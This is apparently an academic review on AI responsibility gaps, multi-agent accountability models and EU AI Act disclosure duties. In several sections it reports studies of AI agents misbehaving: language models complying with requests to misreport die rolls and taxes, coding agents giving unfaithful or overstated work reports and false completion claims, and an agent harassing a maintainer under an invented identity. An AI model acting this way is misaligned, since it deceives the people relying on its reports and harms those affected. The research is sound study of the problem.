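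Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, some harms caused by autonomous machines are blameless, and the designers, manufacturers, regulators or others behind the machine are indirectly to blame for the rest. They think the real question is whether the machine's level of risk is morally acceptable.

### Four gaps, or none

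Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias identified only one of several responsibility gaps. They call his the culpability gap, in which something goes wrong and everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. A gap in moral accountability arises when people can't explain their own conduct to each other. For example, a doctor who relies on an opaque diagnostic system may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient. A gap in public accountability arises when officials can't explain decisions to citizens, often because discretion has moved from caseworkers to programmers and private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for American states who could not or would not explain mistakes in the systems that allocated welfare benefits. The fourth gap, in active responsibility,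 arises when the people who build or use AI do not recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

Only the culpability gap depends on machines being unpredictable, and even that gap can arise in a large bureaucracy with no computers. The other gaps need different remedies. A contract can oblige a supplier to explain its system to a welfare office, and training can teach engineers about their duties, but neither makes anyone blameworthy for an accident nobody could foresee. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci therefore distrust purely technical or legal fixes. They want designers to consider the software together with the people and institutions around it, so that the whole responds to human reasons and suits human abilities.

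Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, doubts that the culpability gap is much of a problem. He imagines an engineer who sends out an autonomous vehicle that she can neither control nor predict, without trying to reduce the risks. When it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, however autonomous it is. A gap can therefore arise only where nobody was careless or malicious, and Königs challenges those who worry about gaps to specify when one arises and what conduct the machine's autonomy excuses.

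Königs then asks why a responsibility gap would be bad. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci fear that people who can legitimately avoid blame will take less care. Königs replies that anyone who takes less care is blameworthy for doing so, so the incentive to be careful remains. He adds that it may be fair to make people pay for harm they caused even if they don't deserve blame for it.

Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, objects that a responsibility gap that troubles nobody makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is mostly about the word "gap", since Königs says in a footnote that he would deny that gaps exist if they were problems by definition.

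His argument has two more practical weaknesses. He sets aside the problem of many hands. In the loan example, the developer, the credit team and the scoring company may each have taken reasonable care and still have produced a bad refusal together. His reply about incentives also assumes that somebody can identify the careless person. An engineer who expects nobody to reconstruct what she tested has little reason to fear blame, even if she would deserve it.

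Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a further difficulty when they discuss the comparison between AI and bridges. A bridge sometimes collapses through nobody's fault, and society accepts this if the builders took every reasonable precaution. But engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, and part of the dispute is whether anyone can set similar standards for AI. Without such standards, it is hard to say whether the lender was careless to let its agent move the cut-off for months before anyone looked.

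### An impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, try to replace this argument with a proof. They model a group of people and AI agents who influence one another, and divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, as if it were a cake. Their theorem states that once the agents are autonomous enough, no division can satisfy four axioms at once:

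- Attributability: a party can have a share only if its action affected the outcome.
- Foreseeability bound: a party's share can't exceed the probability of the outcome, given the party's action and what it knew at the time.
- Non-vacuity: at least one party's share must reach some minimum, however small.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies to feedback loops that contain both people and agents. For example, a trader and a trading agent form such a loop if each adjusts orders in response to the other's. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate an agent's compound autonomy within the loop by multiplying its executive autonomy by its epistemic autonomy. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts in a way its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy is the proportion of uncertainty in the agent's beliefs that remains once the supervisor's beliefs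 are known. If an agent acts in ways its supervisor would not approve 80 per cent of the time, and its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's, its compound autonomy is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

Let A be the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in the loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member of the loop can foresee its joint results with a probability above 1 − A, because every member's prediction has to pass through at least one agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. The foreseeability bound therefore limits each member's share of responsibility to at most 1 − A. If the smallest loop has n members, their shares add up to at most n(1 − A). Completeness requires a total of 1, so the axioms conflict whenever n(1 − A) is less than 1, that is, when A is greater than 1 − 1/n.

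For a loop of one person and two agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. If compound autonomy is 0.8, each member can bear at most 0.2 of the responsibility, so together they can bear at most 0.6, and at least 0.4 is left unassigned. This proof does not use non-vacuity.

Tibebu and Shemtaga work through several invented cases. A group of doctors and diagnostic agents has a compound autonomy of 0.175, far below its threshold of 0.667. A trading firm with ten staff and eight agents reaches 0.621, just below the same threshold, and a slightly more autonomous version, at 0.700, leaves a tenth of the responsibility unassigned. When officials review everything the software produces and the software never reacts to them, there is no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga consider the arrangement governable at any level of autonomy. They conclude that audits and oversight boards can't help a group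 above the threshold unless they make its agents less autonomous.

### Testing the axioms

The foreseeability bound can leave responsibility unassigned even when there is no AI agent or feedback loop. Suppose a man, acting alone, drops a brick from a bridge onto a busy road, with a one-in-six chance of hitting a car, and it hits one. Anyone would hold him fully responsible, but the bound limits his share to 1/6. Attributability gives everyone else a share of zero because nobody else did anything, so the remaining five sixths are unassigned.

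This conflicts with Tibebu and Shemtaga's claim that a satisfactory division always exists below the threshold. They construct one by giving each party a share equal to its foresight divided by everyone's total foresight. The share for the man on the bridge is then 1/6 divided by 1/6, or 1, which exceeds the bound. The construction works only if the parties' foresight adds up to at least 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga assert that it does, citing a legal test of causation, but that test concerns what contributed to a harm and sets no minimum on how likely anyone thought the harm was.

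Their hospital example has the same flaw. They report a total of 2.475 for the three members of the loop, which is above 1, but they get it by multiplying three by 0.825, the most that any member could foresee. If each member actually gave a patient's death a 5 per cent chance, the total would be 0.15. Most accidents are unlikely beforehand, so these axioms would leave much of the responsibility for them unassigned whether or not AI was involved.

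The limit of 1 − A is also doubtful. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive it from how little the members know about one another's beliefs, but people can foresee a frequent outcome without knowing those beliefs. If an agent refuses nine applicants in ten, a credit officer can predict a refusal with 90 per cent confidence without knowing how the agent reasons. An intermediate step in the paper's appendix includes the outcome's ordinary probability, but the final limit omits it.

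The model also leaves out the people whom most critics of Matthias would blame. Only members of the loop can have a share of responsibility, so the developer who built the agent and the directors who approved it have none, although their earlier decisions affected the result. Software in the loop can have a share, but *Asymmetric Communication* (Fenoglio, 2026) argues that responsibility can't pass to language models, because they do not take part in the human practice of making commitments and answering challenges to them. If this is right, only the human's 0.2 counts in the three-member loop, and the other 0.8 is unassigned. In any loop with one human, some responsibility would then be unassigned whenever compound autonomy is above zero, so the threshold would have no purpose.

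Oddly, the threshold also rises with the size of the loop, from 0.5 for two members to 0.9 for ten. Each new member brings another allowance of responsibility, so a lender could satisfy the theorem by adding employees. Bovens, by contrast, regards many hands as an obstacle to accountability.

Lawyers have long used rules that conflict with these axioms. Strict liability makes a party pay for harm it could not foresee, which violates the foreseeability bound. Vicarious liability makes an employer answer for an employee's act even if the employer did nothing to cause it, which violates attributability. Under joint and several liability, a victim can recover the full loss from any one of several wrongdoers, so their liabilities add up to more than 1. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves mention this last rule as a precedent for the shared arrangements they favor.

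They might reply that these rules settle who pays, whereas the axioms concern blame. But the man on the bridge is a case of blame, and the bound gives the wrong answer. They base the bound partly on a legal theory that liability should match the probability that the defendant caused the harm. That probability differs from the chance of harm beforehand. Once the brick has hit the car, the probability that the man caused the damage is 1.

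Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 random groups, each with five people and five agents, and found that responsibility went unassigned in every group with a mixed loop above the threshold and in none below it. They calculated the unassigned amount as 1 − n(1 − A), which is positive exactly when A exceeds 1 − 1/n, so the result was certain before they ran the program. The simulations show that the code follows the formula, and Tibebu and Shemtaga describe them as a check of internal consistency. The simulations did not search for divisions of responsibility that satisfy the axioms, so they could not have revealed the problem below the threshold. The randomly generated numbers also don't measure how autonomous real agents are.

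When people and agents keep reacting to each other, no single participant may be able to foresee the result, and it may be impossible to single out one of them to blame. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that responsibility can still be assigned if a group can be responsible for what it caused together, as companies often are in court.

### Gaps made on purpose

The people in Matthias's examples would presumably have prevented the harm if they could, but others may prefer not to know what their software does. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on organisations that use the absence of accountability to their advantage, and describe their AI as objective and free of human influence to shield themselves. They also examine an incident in which an agent built with the open-source system OpenClaw attacked a volunteer software maintainer online after the maintainer had rejected its code. The agent used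 an invented human identity, and nobody could identify the person running it.

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested in 13 experiments whether delegation makes it easier to cheat. In the first main study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported, so anyone could make money by reporting higher numbers. One group reported the rolls themselves, and 95 per cent were honest. The others handed the reporting to a simple program, and the researchers varied how they instructed it:

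| How people gave instructions | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, produced nearly the same figures. To cheat by writing rules, participants had to tell the program to misreport specific rolls, for example to report a six when the die showed a two. With the dial, they only had to ask for profit, and the program misreported the rolls without being told how. Köbis and colleagues think this let people cheat without having to see themselves as dishonest.

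Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so people who set it at random would have appeared honest about 14 per cent of the time, close to the 15 per cent reported. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the numbers reported instead of sorting people into categories, which suggests that the effect is real even if the percentages exaggerate it. Participants could earn at most 60 cents, and the cheating did not obviously harm anyone. A manager with a bonus or reputation at stake might behave differently.

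Instructions in ordinary language did not have the same effect as the dial. When 390 people wrote instructions for both a human and a language model, they asked for some cheating in about a quarter of them, with no clear difference between instructions for the human and those for the model. In a later experiment on declaring income for tax, where the tax went to the Red Cross, people asked machines to declare 82.9 per cent of their earnings and humans to declare 85.0 per cent, a small but statistically significant difference.

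The larger difference was in how often agents obeyed the instructions. Across the two tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, although they earned more by complying. On the die rolls, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98 per cent of these requests and Llama 3.3 with 79 per cent. On the tax task, the models complied about 60 per cent of the time. The most effective remedy was to end the user's instructions with an explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, which works only if somebody has anticipated that form. Developers have since replaced all four models, so the compliance rates may no longer hold, though the behaviour of the people who set the dial has probably changed less.

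A human assistant who refuses to falsify a tax return protects both the public and the employer who asked him to do it. DeBardeleben observes that a human operator knows a bad decision may damage his own future, whereas software has no career to lose. A lender that tells an agent to reduce defaults, and never asks how it does so, has removed an employee who might have objected to its methods.

These experiments contain no responsibility gap by Königs's test. Someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" and expects the program to lie is to blame for the lies. But she gains an excuse that others will find hard to disprove, because she never wrote down what she wanted. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance, and letting people choose not to delegate. They also suggest that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person.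 The dial's position is evidence of what she asked for, as long as someone else records it.

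## Accounts that software agents owe one another

When the van buyer asks why she was refused, the lender can't answer straight away. Its agent read her payslips and a scoring company's software calculated her score, so the lender needs an account from each of them before it can give her one. Computer scientists studied this problem before language models could process a loan. They worked on multi-agent systems, in which several programs share a task and each does its part without seeing inside the others. *Accountability in multi-agent organizations* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2023) sets out a formal model of the accounts that such programs owe one another.

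The four researchers, all at the University of Turin, start from a weakness in how designers usually control these programs. Rules state what each agent must do, and sanctions deter agents from breaking them. But a sanction is little help when an agent did its best and failed because of something outside its control. If a flood stops a delivery agent, penalising it will not get the goods delivered. Another agent may be able to send them by a different route, but it may never learn about the flood.

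Baldoni and colleagues borrow their solution from human organisations such as the United Nations Development Programme, whose managers use accounts of past performance to deal with recurring problems. Their earlier article, *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems through Accountable MAS* (MAS are multi-agent systems), objects that people tend to associate accountability with blame, which is only part of it. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences for the account-giver essential, whereas the Turin model is mainly about getting information to an agent that can repair the damage.

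### Agreements

The basic unit of the model is the accountability agreement, written AA(x, y, r, u). Once condition r holds, agent x (the account-giver) must give agent y (the account-taker) an account of task u if y asks for one. The agreement requires x to be able to explain how the task went, but not to carry it out.

Baldoni and colleagues use a bakery as their example. Harold, the owner, has an agreement with each customer about the making of her bread, which applies once she has placed an order. Only a customer who has ordered can ask Harold how her loaf is coming along.

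The agreement creates a right to ask and a duty to answer, which Baldoni and colleagues call the normative dimension of accountability. They add a structural dimension, the ability to answer. An account-giver must have some control over the task and know what happened, either from doing the work or from the accounts of those who did. In their view, this requirement distinguishes accountability from a business contract, which only creates obligations.

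Harold may not use the oven himself. If his employees owe him no accounts, he can still make the agreement with his customer, but he will have no account to give her. Baldoni and colleagues therefore say that an agreement alone is not accountability. Further agreements must connect Harold to whoever is responsible for each step, in the forward-looking sense of having a duty to see that it is done.

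### The bakery in symbols

To check whether those connections exist, a designer first has to write the task down precisely. The model uses a notation called precedence logic, which builds a workflow out of events with three operators:

- a ∨ b (choice): at least one of a and b happens.
- a ∧ b (interleaving): both happen, in either order.
- a · b (ordering): a happens before b, though other events may come between them.

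The bakery's workflow is (knead ∧ heat) · bake · sell. Somebody kneads the dough and somebody heats the oven, in either order. Baking follows, and then the sale.

A calculation called residuation works out how much of a workflow remains after an event. The notation u/e means what is left of workflow u once event e has occurred. If nothing remains to be done, the result is ⊤, the symbol for "true". If the workflow can no longer succeed, the result is 0. For the last two steps at the bakery:

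- (bake · sell)/bake = sell
- sell/sell = ⊤
- (bake · sell)/sell = 0

The last line is 0 because the sale came before the baking. Each event can happen only once in this logic, so no later sale can correct the order. For interleaved events, the calculation treats each part separately, so (knead ∧ heat)/knead leaves only heat.

In the example, Mike kneads, Bart heats the oven and bakes, and Sheila sells. Baldoni and colleagues call this workflow grounded because someone is responsible for every step. Harold answers to the customer for the whole process, and each employee answers to Harold for their own steps. Accounts reach the customer through a feedback chain. If she asks about the baking, Harold asks Bart and passes Bart's account back to her.

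The model also delays Harold's right to ask Bart about the baking until the customer has ordered, Mike has kneaded the dough and Bart has heated the oven, because before then Bart has no baking to report. If the bakery could make the bread in two ways, the model would keep a separate set of chains for each.

Baldoni and colleagues prove that a workflow with this structure has a feedback chain for every part of it. For a single step, the responsible agent can answer directly. For a larger task, each account-giver can combine the accounts it receives about the parts. The result follows almost immediately from the definitions, which only allow structures where every branch ends with someone responsible. It is most useful as a checklist for designers, who can go through a workflow and look for steps that no chain reaches. The Turin group has also described a tool that checks a set of agreements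 automatically.

### A missing agreement in the loan case

The loan decision is a workflow of three steps, read · score · decide. The lender's agent is responsible for reading the documents and applying the cut-off, and the scoring company is responsible for the score. A full set of agreements would be:

| Account-giver | Account-taker | Subject of the account |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Applicant | The whole decision |
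| Lender's agent | Lender | Reading the documents |
| Scoring company | Lender | Calculating the score |
| Lender's agent | Lender | Applying the cut-off |

Suppose the lender's contract with the scoring company doesn't require the company to explain its scores. The lender still owes the applicant an account of the whole decision. It can tell her that the agent entered her income for one month as zero, that the company returned a score of 561 and that the cut-off was 580. She will surely want to know whether the correct income would have given her the other 19 points. The scoring company could tell her, but it doesn't owe her or the lender an answer.

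In this version of the story, the fault lies in the set of agreements, since nobody has broken one. A designer could have found it before the first application arrived. The lender could fix this by refusing to buy scores without a right to an explanation. Alternatively, the applicant could have an agreement directly with the scoring company. The CJEU took roughly this approach in the SCHUFA case, when it held that a credit agency's score can itself be a decision. Going through the lender is easier for the applicant because she has only one party to ask, but it depends on the lender passing on her questions.

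Even a complete set of agreements may leave her with a poor explanation, because the logic defines an account as just a sequence of events relevant to the task. "Documents read, score calculated, cut-off applied" would qualify. Any further detail has to come from the account template, a part of the agreement in which the designer lists what an account must contain. A useful template for the scoring step would require the factors and their weights, which SCHUFA withheld as trade secrets.

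### From a request to a repair

An agreement passes through three states. The van buyer's agreement with the lender is inactive until the lender refuses her. The refusal makes it ready, so she may ask for an account. When she asks, it becomes engaged, and the lender must answer. The answer returns the agreement to the ready state, so she can ask again. Baldoni and colleagues also prove that accountability persists while the work goes on, as long as no event makes the condition for asking impossible.

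An account can reveal that a task has failed. If the events in it reduce the workflow to 0, the account is evidence of an abnormal event that disrupts the work, which Baldoni and colleagues call a perturbation. For example, when the bakery's oven breaks, Bart gives an account of the breakdown to Harold, who is responsible for scheduling a repair.

To include the repair in the formal workflow, a designer adds it as an alternative:

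(original workflow) ∨ (events of the failure · repair)

After the oven has broken and Harold has scheduled the repair, the original workflow has a residual of 0 but the alternative has a residual of ⊤. Only one side of a choice has to succeed, so the whole expression is ⊤. Baldoni and colleagues prove that this still works when the failed task is a small part of a larger one. They combine this result with the one about feedback chains. If every part of a workflow has a chain, an account of a failure in any part can reach the agent in charge of recovery.

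These proofs guarantee less than readers may infer from words like "robust" and "available". The symbol ⊤ means only that the process has ended in a way the designer accepted beforehand. In the bakery example, the process ends this way when Harold has booked a repair, even though the customer has no bread. A lender could satisfy the same proposition with a recovery step that sends refused applicants an apology.

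The agents in the model can also ignore their obligations, though they may face sanctions. Proving that an account is available therefore shows that one agent has the right to ask and another can answer. Whether the second agent answers depends on its programming.

To help with that programming, Baldoni and colleagues link accounts to the goals that agents pursue. They announce six rules for this but describe five:

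| Rule | Situation | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Be-Accountable | An account-taker has made a legitimate request | The account-giver adopts the goal of producing the account |
| Auditing | An agent needs information for its own goal and may already ask for it | It requests an account |
| Activate | An agent needs information but may not ask yet | It tries to bring about the condition that would let it ask |
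| Alert | An agent has failed at a task | It produces an account of the failure without waiting for a request |
| Treatment | An account of a problem has arrived | The agent responsible for the remedy carries it out |

The Alert rule matters most for the flooded road problem. An agent that could help may not know that anything is wrong, so it can't start the conversation. The rule solves this by treating every failure as if another agent had already asked for an account of it.

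### The model as software

Baldoni and colleagues built the model into JaCaMo, a platform for programming multi-agent systems. Its agents are programs with beliefs, goals and hand-written plans, and an organisational layer gives them roles and issues obligations. The extension lets a designer write accountability agreements into the organisation's specification, and the platform turns these agreements into permissions to ask and obligations to answer. It also lets an agent mark one of the organisation's goals as failed, which standard JaCaMo does not allow.

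The article describes three programs. In the bakery program, Sheila prices bread by the type of flour, but she doesn't know the type. She gets authorisation from the owner and asks Bart. If Bart doesn't know either, he asks Mike. In a delivery program, truck drivers Alice and Bob each have the right to ask why the other is late. The late driver gives a reason and a list of roads, which the other driver then avoids. In a variant, a driver can ask why the other arrived early and learn which roads the other took.

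The third program concerns a building company that fails to prepare a site. The company's account contains an error code, and the engineer has one remedy for a flood and another for archaeological remains. If there are remains, the engineer's program removes them and has the company try again. A human engineer might have wanted to consult an archaeologist first, but the agreement includes only these two remedies.

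An industrial example in *Reimagining Robust Distributed Systems* shows more clearly why such reports can be better than sanctions. Five robots share the job of pressing metal plates. When a delivery of plates is late, the robot that feeds the press queries the conveyor for the number remaining. If five to ten remain, the robot slows production to 70 per cent; if two to four remain, to 30 per cent; and if one or none remains, it stops. The conveyor could have reported the stock at any time, but it had no information indicating that the number mattered.

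The programs show that the agreements can run as code and an agent can report a failure without knowing how to fix it. Baldoni and colleagues report no field trial, and they don't measure whether a system survives more failures with these agreements than without them. *Exceptions and Accountability for Robust Applications of JaCaMo*, a follow-up by the same group, presents exception handling and the feedback chains as separate extensions of the platform.

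The flour example also reveals an error in the article's formal definition of a feedback chain, which requires that the higher account-taker be entitled to ask whenever the lower one is. Bart can question Mike at any time, but Sheila needs authorisation to question Bart, so their chain does not meet the definition. It still works, because Bart can always get an answer for her. The definition should require the reverse, that Bart can question Mike whenever Sheila can question Bart. The difference would matter to a loan applicant who had a right to an answer today from a lender that could not question its supplier until next month.

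### Steps that nobody listed

The model depends on three assumptions: someone is responsible for every step, accounts are truthful, and designers have foreseen the failures. These assumptions are reasonable for a bakery or a metal press, but all three are harder to rely on with agents built on language models.

A designer can assign the steps at the bakery because she knows what they are. A language-model agent chooses its steps as it works, and it may delegate some of them to other agents, which may delegate parts of them further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains of delegation, since a user can't reasonably audit an agent many links away. It proposes "liability firebreaks", points where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the user for renewed authority. It also calls for a permanent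 record of who delegated what to whom.

In the Turin model's terms, a firebreak makes someone responsible for the steps that nobody listed. That has to be the company behind the agent, because software has no money to pay compensation. The agent could instead stop and ask, which keeps a human involved, but if it did so at every handover, its user might soon approve requests without reading them.

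Some designers avoid the problem by fixing the roles. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) studies language-model agents that work in sequence, each with a specialised role, and aims for a pipeline that developers can trace and debug. This is similar to Mike, Bart and Sheila. This approach suits work that always follows the same stages, which probably includes most small loans, but it gives up some of the flexibility that leads people to use agents.

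Baldoni and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes a fixed distribution of responsibilities. They defer changes in responsibility to later work, for example when an agent leaves the organisation or an overloaded agent's tasks are split among several others.

### Accounts that are wrong or incomplete

In the model, an account is sound because the agent giving it did the work or got its information from the agents that did. This shows that the agent has access to the relevant information, but not that its account is accurate. The gap hardly matters for hand-written programs. The conveyor copies the number of plates from its inventory, so only a programming error would make it report a different number. A language model generates a new account each time, and that account can differ from what the agent did.

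In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 work reports by agents writing software for real developers against the agents' own records. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the reports, or 37 per cent. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully support it, so the figure includes reports with claims that were not shown to be false.

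They also examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after users challenged them. In 69 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One user reported that a program couldn't find its database tables. The agent changed the code and said that the tables would now exist. It discovered that its new routine discarded every database command only after the user restarted the server, got the same errors and complained.

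A developer can restart a server to test what an agent tells her. The van buyer has no such test, and neither does an agent that receives only a report from lower in the chain. If one agent overstates its success, each agent above it may pass the claim on without detecting the error, so the structure meant to guarantee sound accounts could spread the overstatement.

Handovers between agents may be a particular weakness. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers took away a tool that an agent needed and assigned its unfinished step to another system. The step remained unfinished, but false reports of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 per cent across nine deployments of language models. The researchers made both changes together, so it is unclear which caused the increase. But the combination is probably common in practice, because an agent that loses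 a tool has good reason to hand over the step that requires it.

An accurate account may also leave out what matters. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, recorded agents at work on 37 programming tasks and prepared 4,799 questions about failures, risks, decisions and progress. They then compared how many of these questions could be answered from different sources:

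| Source of the answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |
| A language model with the full record of the work | 92.7% |
| A language model with everything shown on the agent's screen | 73.6% |
| A language model with the agent's routine reports | 52.0% |

The gap between the full record and the reports was still 35 percentage points at the end of 30 tasks in which the agent had fixed the fault. In one task, the agent noticed that a password change could crash the website for some users when they next visited from another device, but its reports did not convey this. More often, the reports mentioned a matter but gave too little detail to answer a question about it. Adding another mention without more detail made no detectable difference.

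These results support Baldoni and colleagues' emphasis on the right to ask, since direct questions recovered far more than routine reports did. However, Xu and colleagues questioned copies of the agents that still had the whole context of the work. A lender that questions its agent three weeks after a refusal may find that the context is gone. The account-taker also has to know what to ask. A supervisor who has never heard of the password problem will not ask about it, and the Alert rule helps only if the agent treats the problem as a failure.

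Yang and colleagues built a detector that partly addresses the problem of unfaithful reports. It compares each claim in a report with the record of the work and judges whether the record supports it. The detector scored 93 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, about 13 points better than asking the same language model to look for unfaithful claims. Both methods need a record to compare the report with. More generally, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that no agent system can be accountable unless someone can reconstruct its behaviour from trustworthy evidence. Accounts from language-model agents therefore need supporting evidence as well as responsibility, which is the only basis for accounts in the Turin model.

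### Failures that look like success

Baldoni and colleagues expect designers to identify the relevant kinds of failure in advance, although each agent can decide how to respond. This works when a failure stops the job, as a broken oven does. The lender's agent met an unreadable payslip, entered a zero and carried on. The reading, scoring and decision happened in the right order, so the residual of the workflow is ⊤. Nothing went wrong by the model's definition, so the Alert rule never applied.

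A designer who anticipated unreadable pages could have defined them as a failure and required an account that names the month, but would probably have told the agent to ask for a better photograph instead. The model is therefore most useful for failures that someone expects but that the agent doing the task cannot repair.

Language-model agents make this kind of foresight harder. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe that these agents' workflows frequently run into exceptions, which existing methods often handle superficially. Such an agent can also improvise its way past an obstacle. This is usually a strength, but a bad improvisation, as with the zero, removes the sign that there was a problem.

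### Agents that can argue

Cranefield and Oren regard the Turin model as a well-founded and practical way to handle the information phase of accountability, but they criticize it for covering only that phase. It suits agents that are designed to be fairly similar, share a view of the task, and can settle a question with a single account made up of events. Cranefield and Oren want accountability to work among agents with different owners, goals and rules, and between agents and people. Such parties often disagree about what should have happened, so they need to be able to debate it.

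Their story of the late delivery robot in an earthquake zone illustrates the difference. As a sequence of events, the robot's account would be that it left its route, met an obstacle and needed another robot to clear the way, which doesn't explain why it hadn't asked for a new map. The operator learned about the rule on old maps by asking a follow-up question, and the robot's map was only two hours old. A designer would have had to foresee the whole incident to include "reason for not requesting a map" in an account template.

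After changing the rule, the operator sends a large drone with the missing supplies and tells the mapping drones to fly more often for a week, which means postponing their maintenance. The next day is very cold, and a mapping drone falls out of the sky because its battery check ignored temperature. The drone's origin in a warm country probably explains the omission. The operator gives every drone a better check. A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor investigates and finds that the drones had missed their maintenance and that the operator had not consulted a technician before postponing it. The supervisor makes consulting one compulsory.

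The scenario is invented, but it raises two difficulties for the Turin model. The human operator also has to give an account, and the fault lies in a remedy produced by an earlier accountability process. Baldoni and colleagues assume for simplicity that recovery steps do not fail. They note that designers can add a recovery step for a failed recovery, and another for that one, but must stop somewhere. The supervisor didn't need recovery steps designed in advance, because she could ask what had happened and think of something new.

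Cranefield and Oren set out a research agenda for software agents that could hold one another to account. An agent would have to decide when an account is worth demanding. If a taxi driver estimates 20 to 30 minutes to the airport and takes 25, the passenger has no grounds for complaint, even if the best possible time was 20. If she arrives 31 minutes late, she could complain, but it may not be worth the effort unless the delay made her miss an expensive flight. Agents should therefore judge one another by whether the work was good enough, and weigh the effort of an inquiry against its likely benefit.

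Agents must also be able to cite bad luck as a defence, but only within limits. A city that builds its drains for the worst storm in 20 years can defend itself after the worst storm in 100 years, provided that other cities build to the same standard. Cranefield and Oren ask how software could represent this kind of best practice and keep up as it changes. The question applies directly to lending agents, for which nobody has yet settled how many misread documents are acceptable.

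An agent could give its entire record as its account, but few people could read it, and a summary may omit the one thing they needed. Xu and colleagues found that the text on the agents' screens was almost four times as long as their reports, but raised the share of correct answers from 52 to 74 per cent. Cranefield and Oren propose that the agent begin with a short account and let the account-taker ask for the rest, including through "why" questions and "what if" questions about how things might have gone under another rule.

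They also worry about remedies that burden everyone. They observe that university staff complain of having to document more and more for approval, often because of somebody else's past mistake. Software agents that demand accounts from others could add to those agents' burden in the same way, but faster. In the earthquake story, every drone gets the new battery check, although perhaps only those from warm countries needed it.

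Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could advise on debates, judgments and remedies, because they have learned from many examples of people holding one another to account. Researchers would first have to find out how often the models produce false information in this role. Cranefield and Oren also propose a shared testbed for comparing approaches, such as a simulated earthquake. It would test separately whether an agent can recognise a sound account, notice that another agent has different beliefs about the world, choose a suitable remedy, and decide when to start an inquiry. The simulation would then become harder and the organisation's goals would change, so agents would have to use accountability to adapt. If language-model agents took part, the testbed would need its own record of events, because an agent's report that it had delivered supplies would not be good evidence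 that they had arrived.

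## What developers and deployers must disclose

The van buyer can ask for an account of the decision only if she knows an AI agent was involved. If her refusal comes from "the Lending Team", she may assume a person read her payslips. Disclosure duties address this by requiring companies to give out information before anyone asks for it.

These duties serve three audiences. An affected person needs to know that an agent is involved in her case. The public, here mostly researchers, journalists and companies thinking of buying the agent, needs to know how the developer built and tested it. A regulator needs details that companies rarely publish, such as failed tests and serious incidents. Information for one audience seldom helps another. For example, a regulator could not use a notice in the van buyer's email to find out how often the software misreads payslips.

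### Developer and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has rules for all three audiences and divides the duties between the developer, which it calls the "provider", and the deployer. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a company can be a provider even if someone else builds the system for it, as long as it offers the system or puts it to use under its own name. A company can be a deployer without having technical control over the system. If the lender's own engineers built its agent, the lender would be both provider and deployer.

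The heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. These are either systems for uses the Act lists, including assessing creditworthiness, screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits, or AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system for a listed use can avoid the high-risk class if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not profile people. The lender's agent could not use this exemption because it evaluates an applicant's finances. A separate product that only turned payslips into figures might well qualify, even though that step went wrong in the van buyer's case.

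For a high-risk system, the main disclosures are:

| Audience | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Design the system so that people know when they are interacting with AI | Tell people that the system makes, or helps to make, decisions about them |
| Public | Register most listed systems in an EU database | Register its use, if it is a public body |
| Regulator | Keep technical documentation and report serious incidents | Report serious incidents and, for some uses, submit an assessment of the effects on people's rights |

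The developer must also give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known limits. Both must keep logs, and Article 86 gives some affected people a right to an explanation.

General-purpose agents complicate this division. A company may sell an agent for general office work, and a lender may then use it to decide loan applications. Under Article 25, a deployer that makes an ordinary system high-risk by changing its purpose takes on the developer's duties. This is fair to the original developer, which never offered a lending product, but the lender would have to document a system it didn't build and would depend on the developer for most of the facts.

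### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

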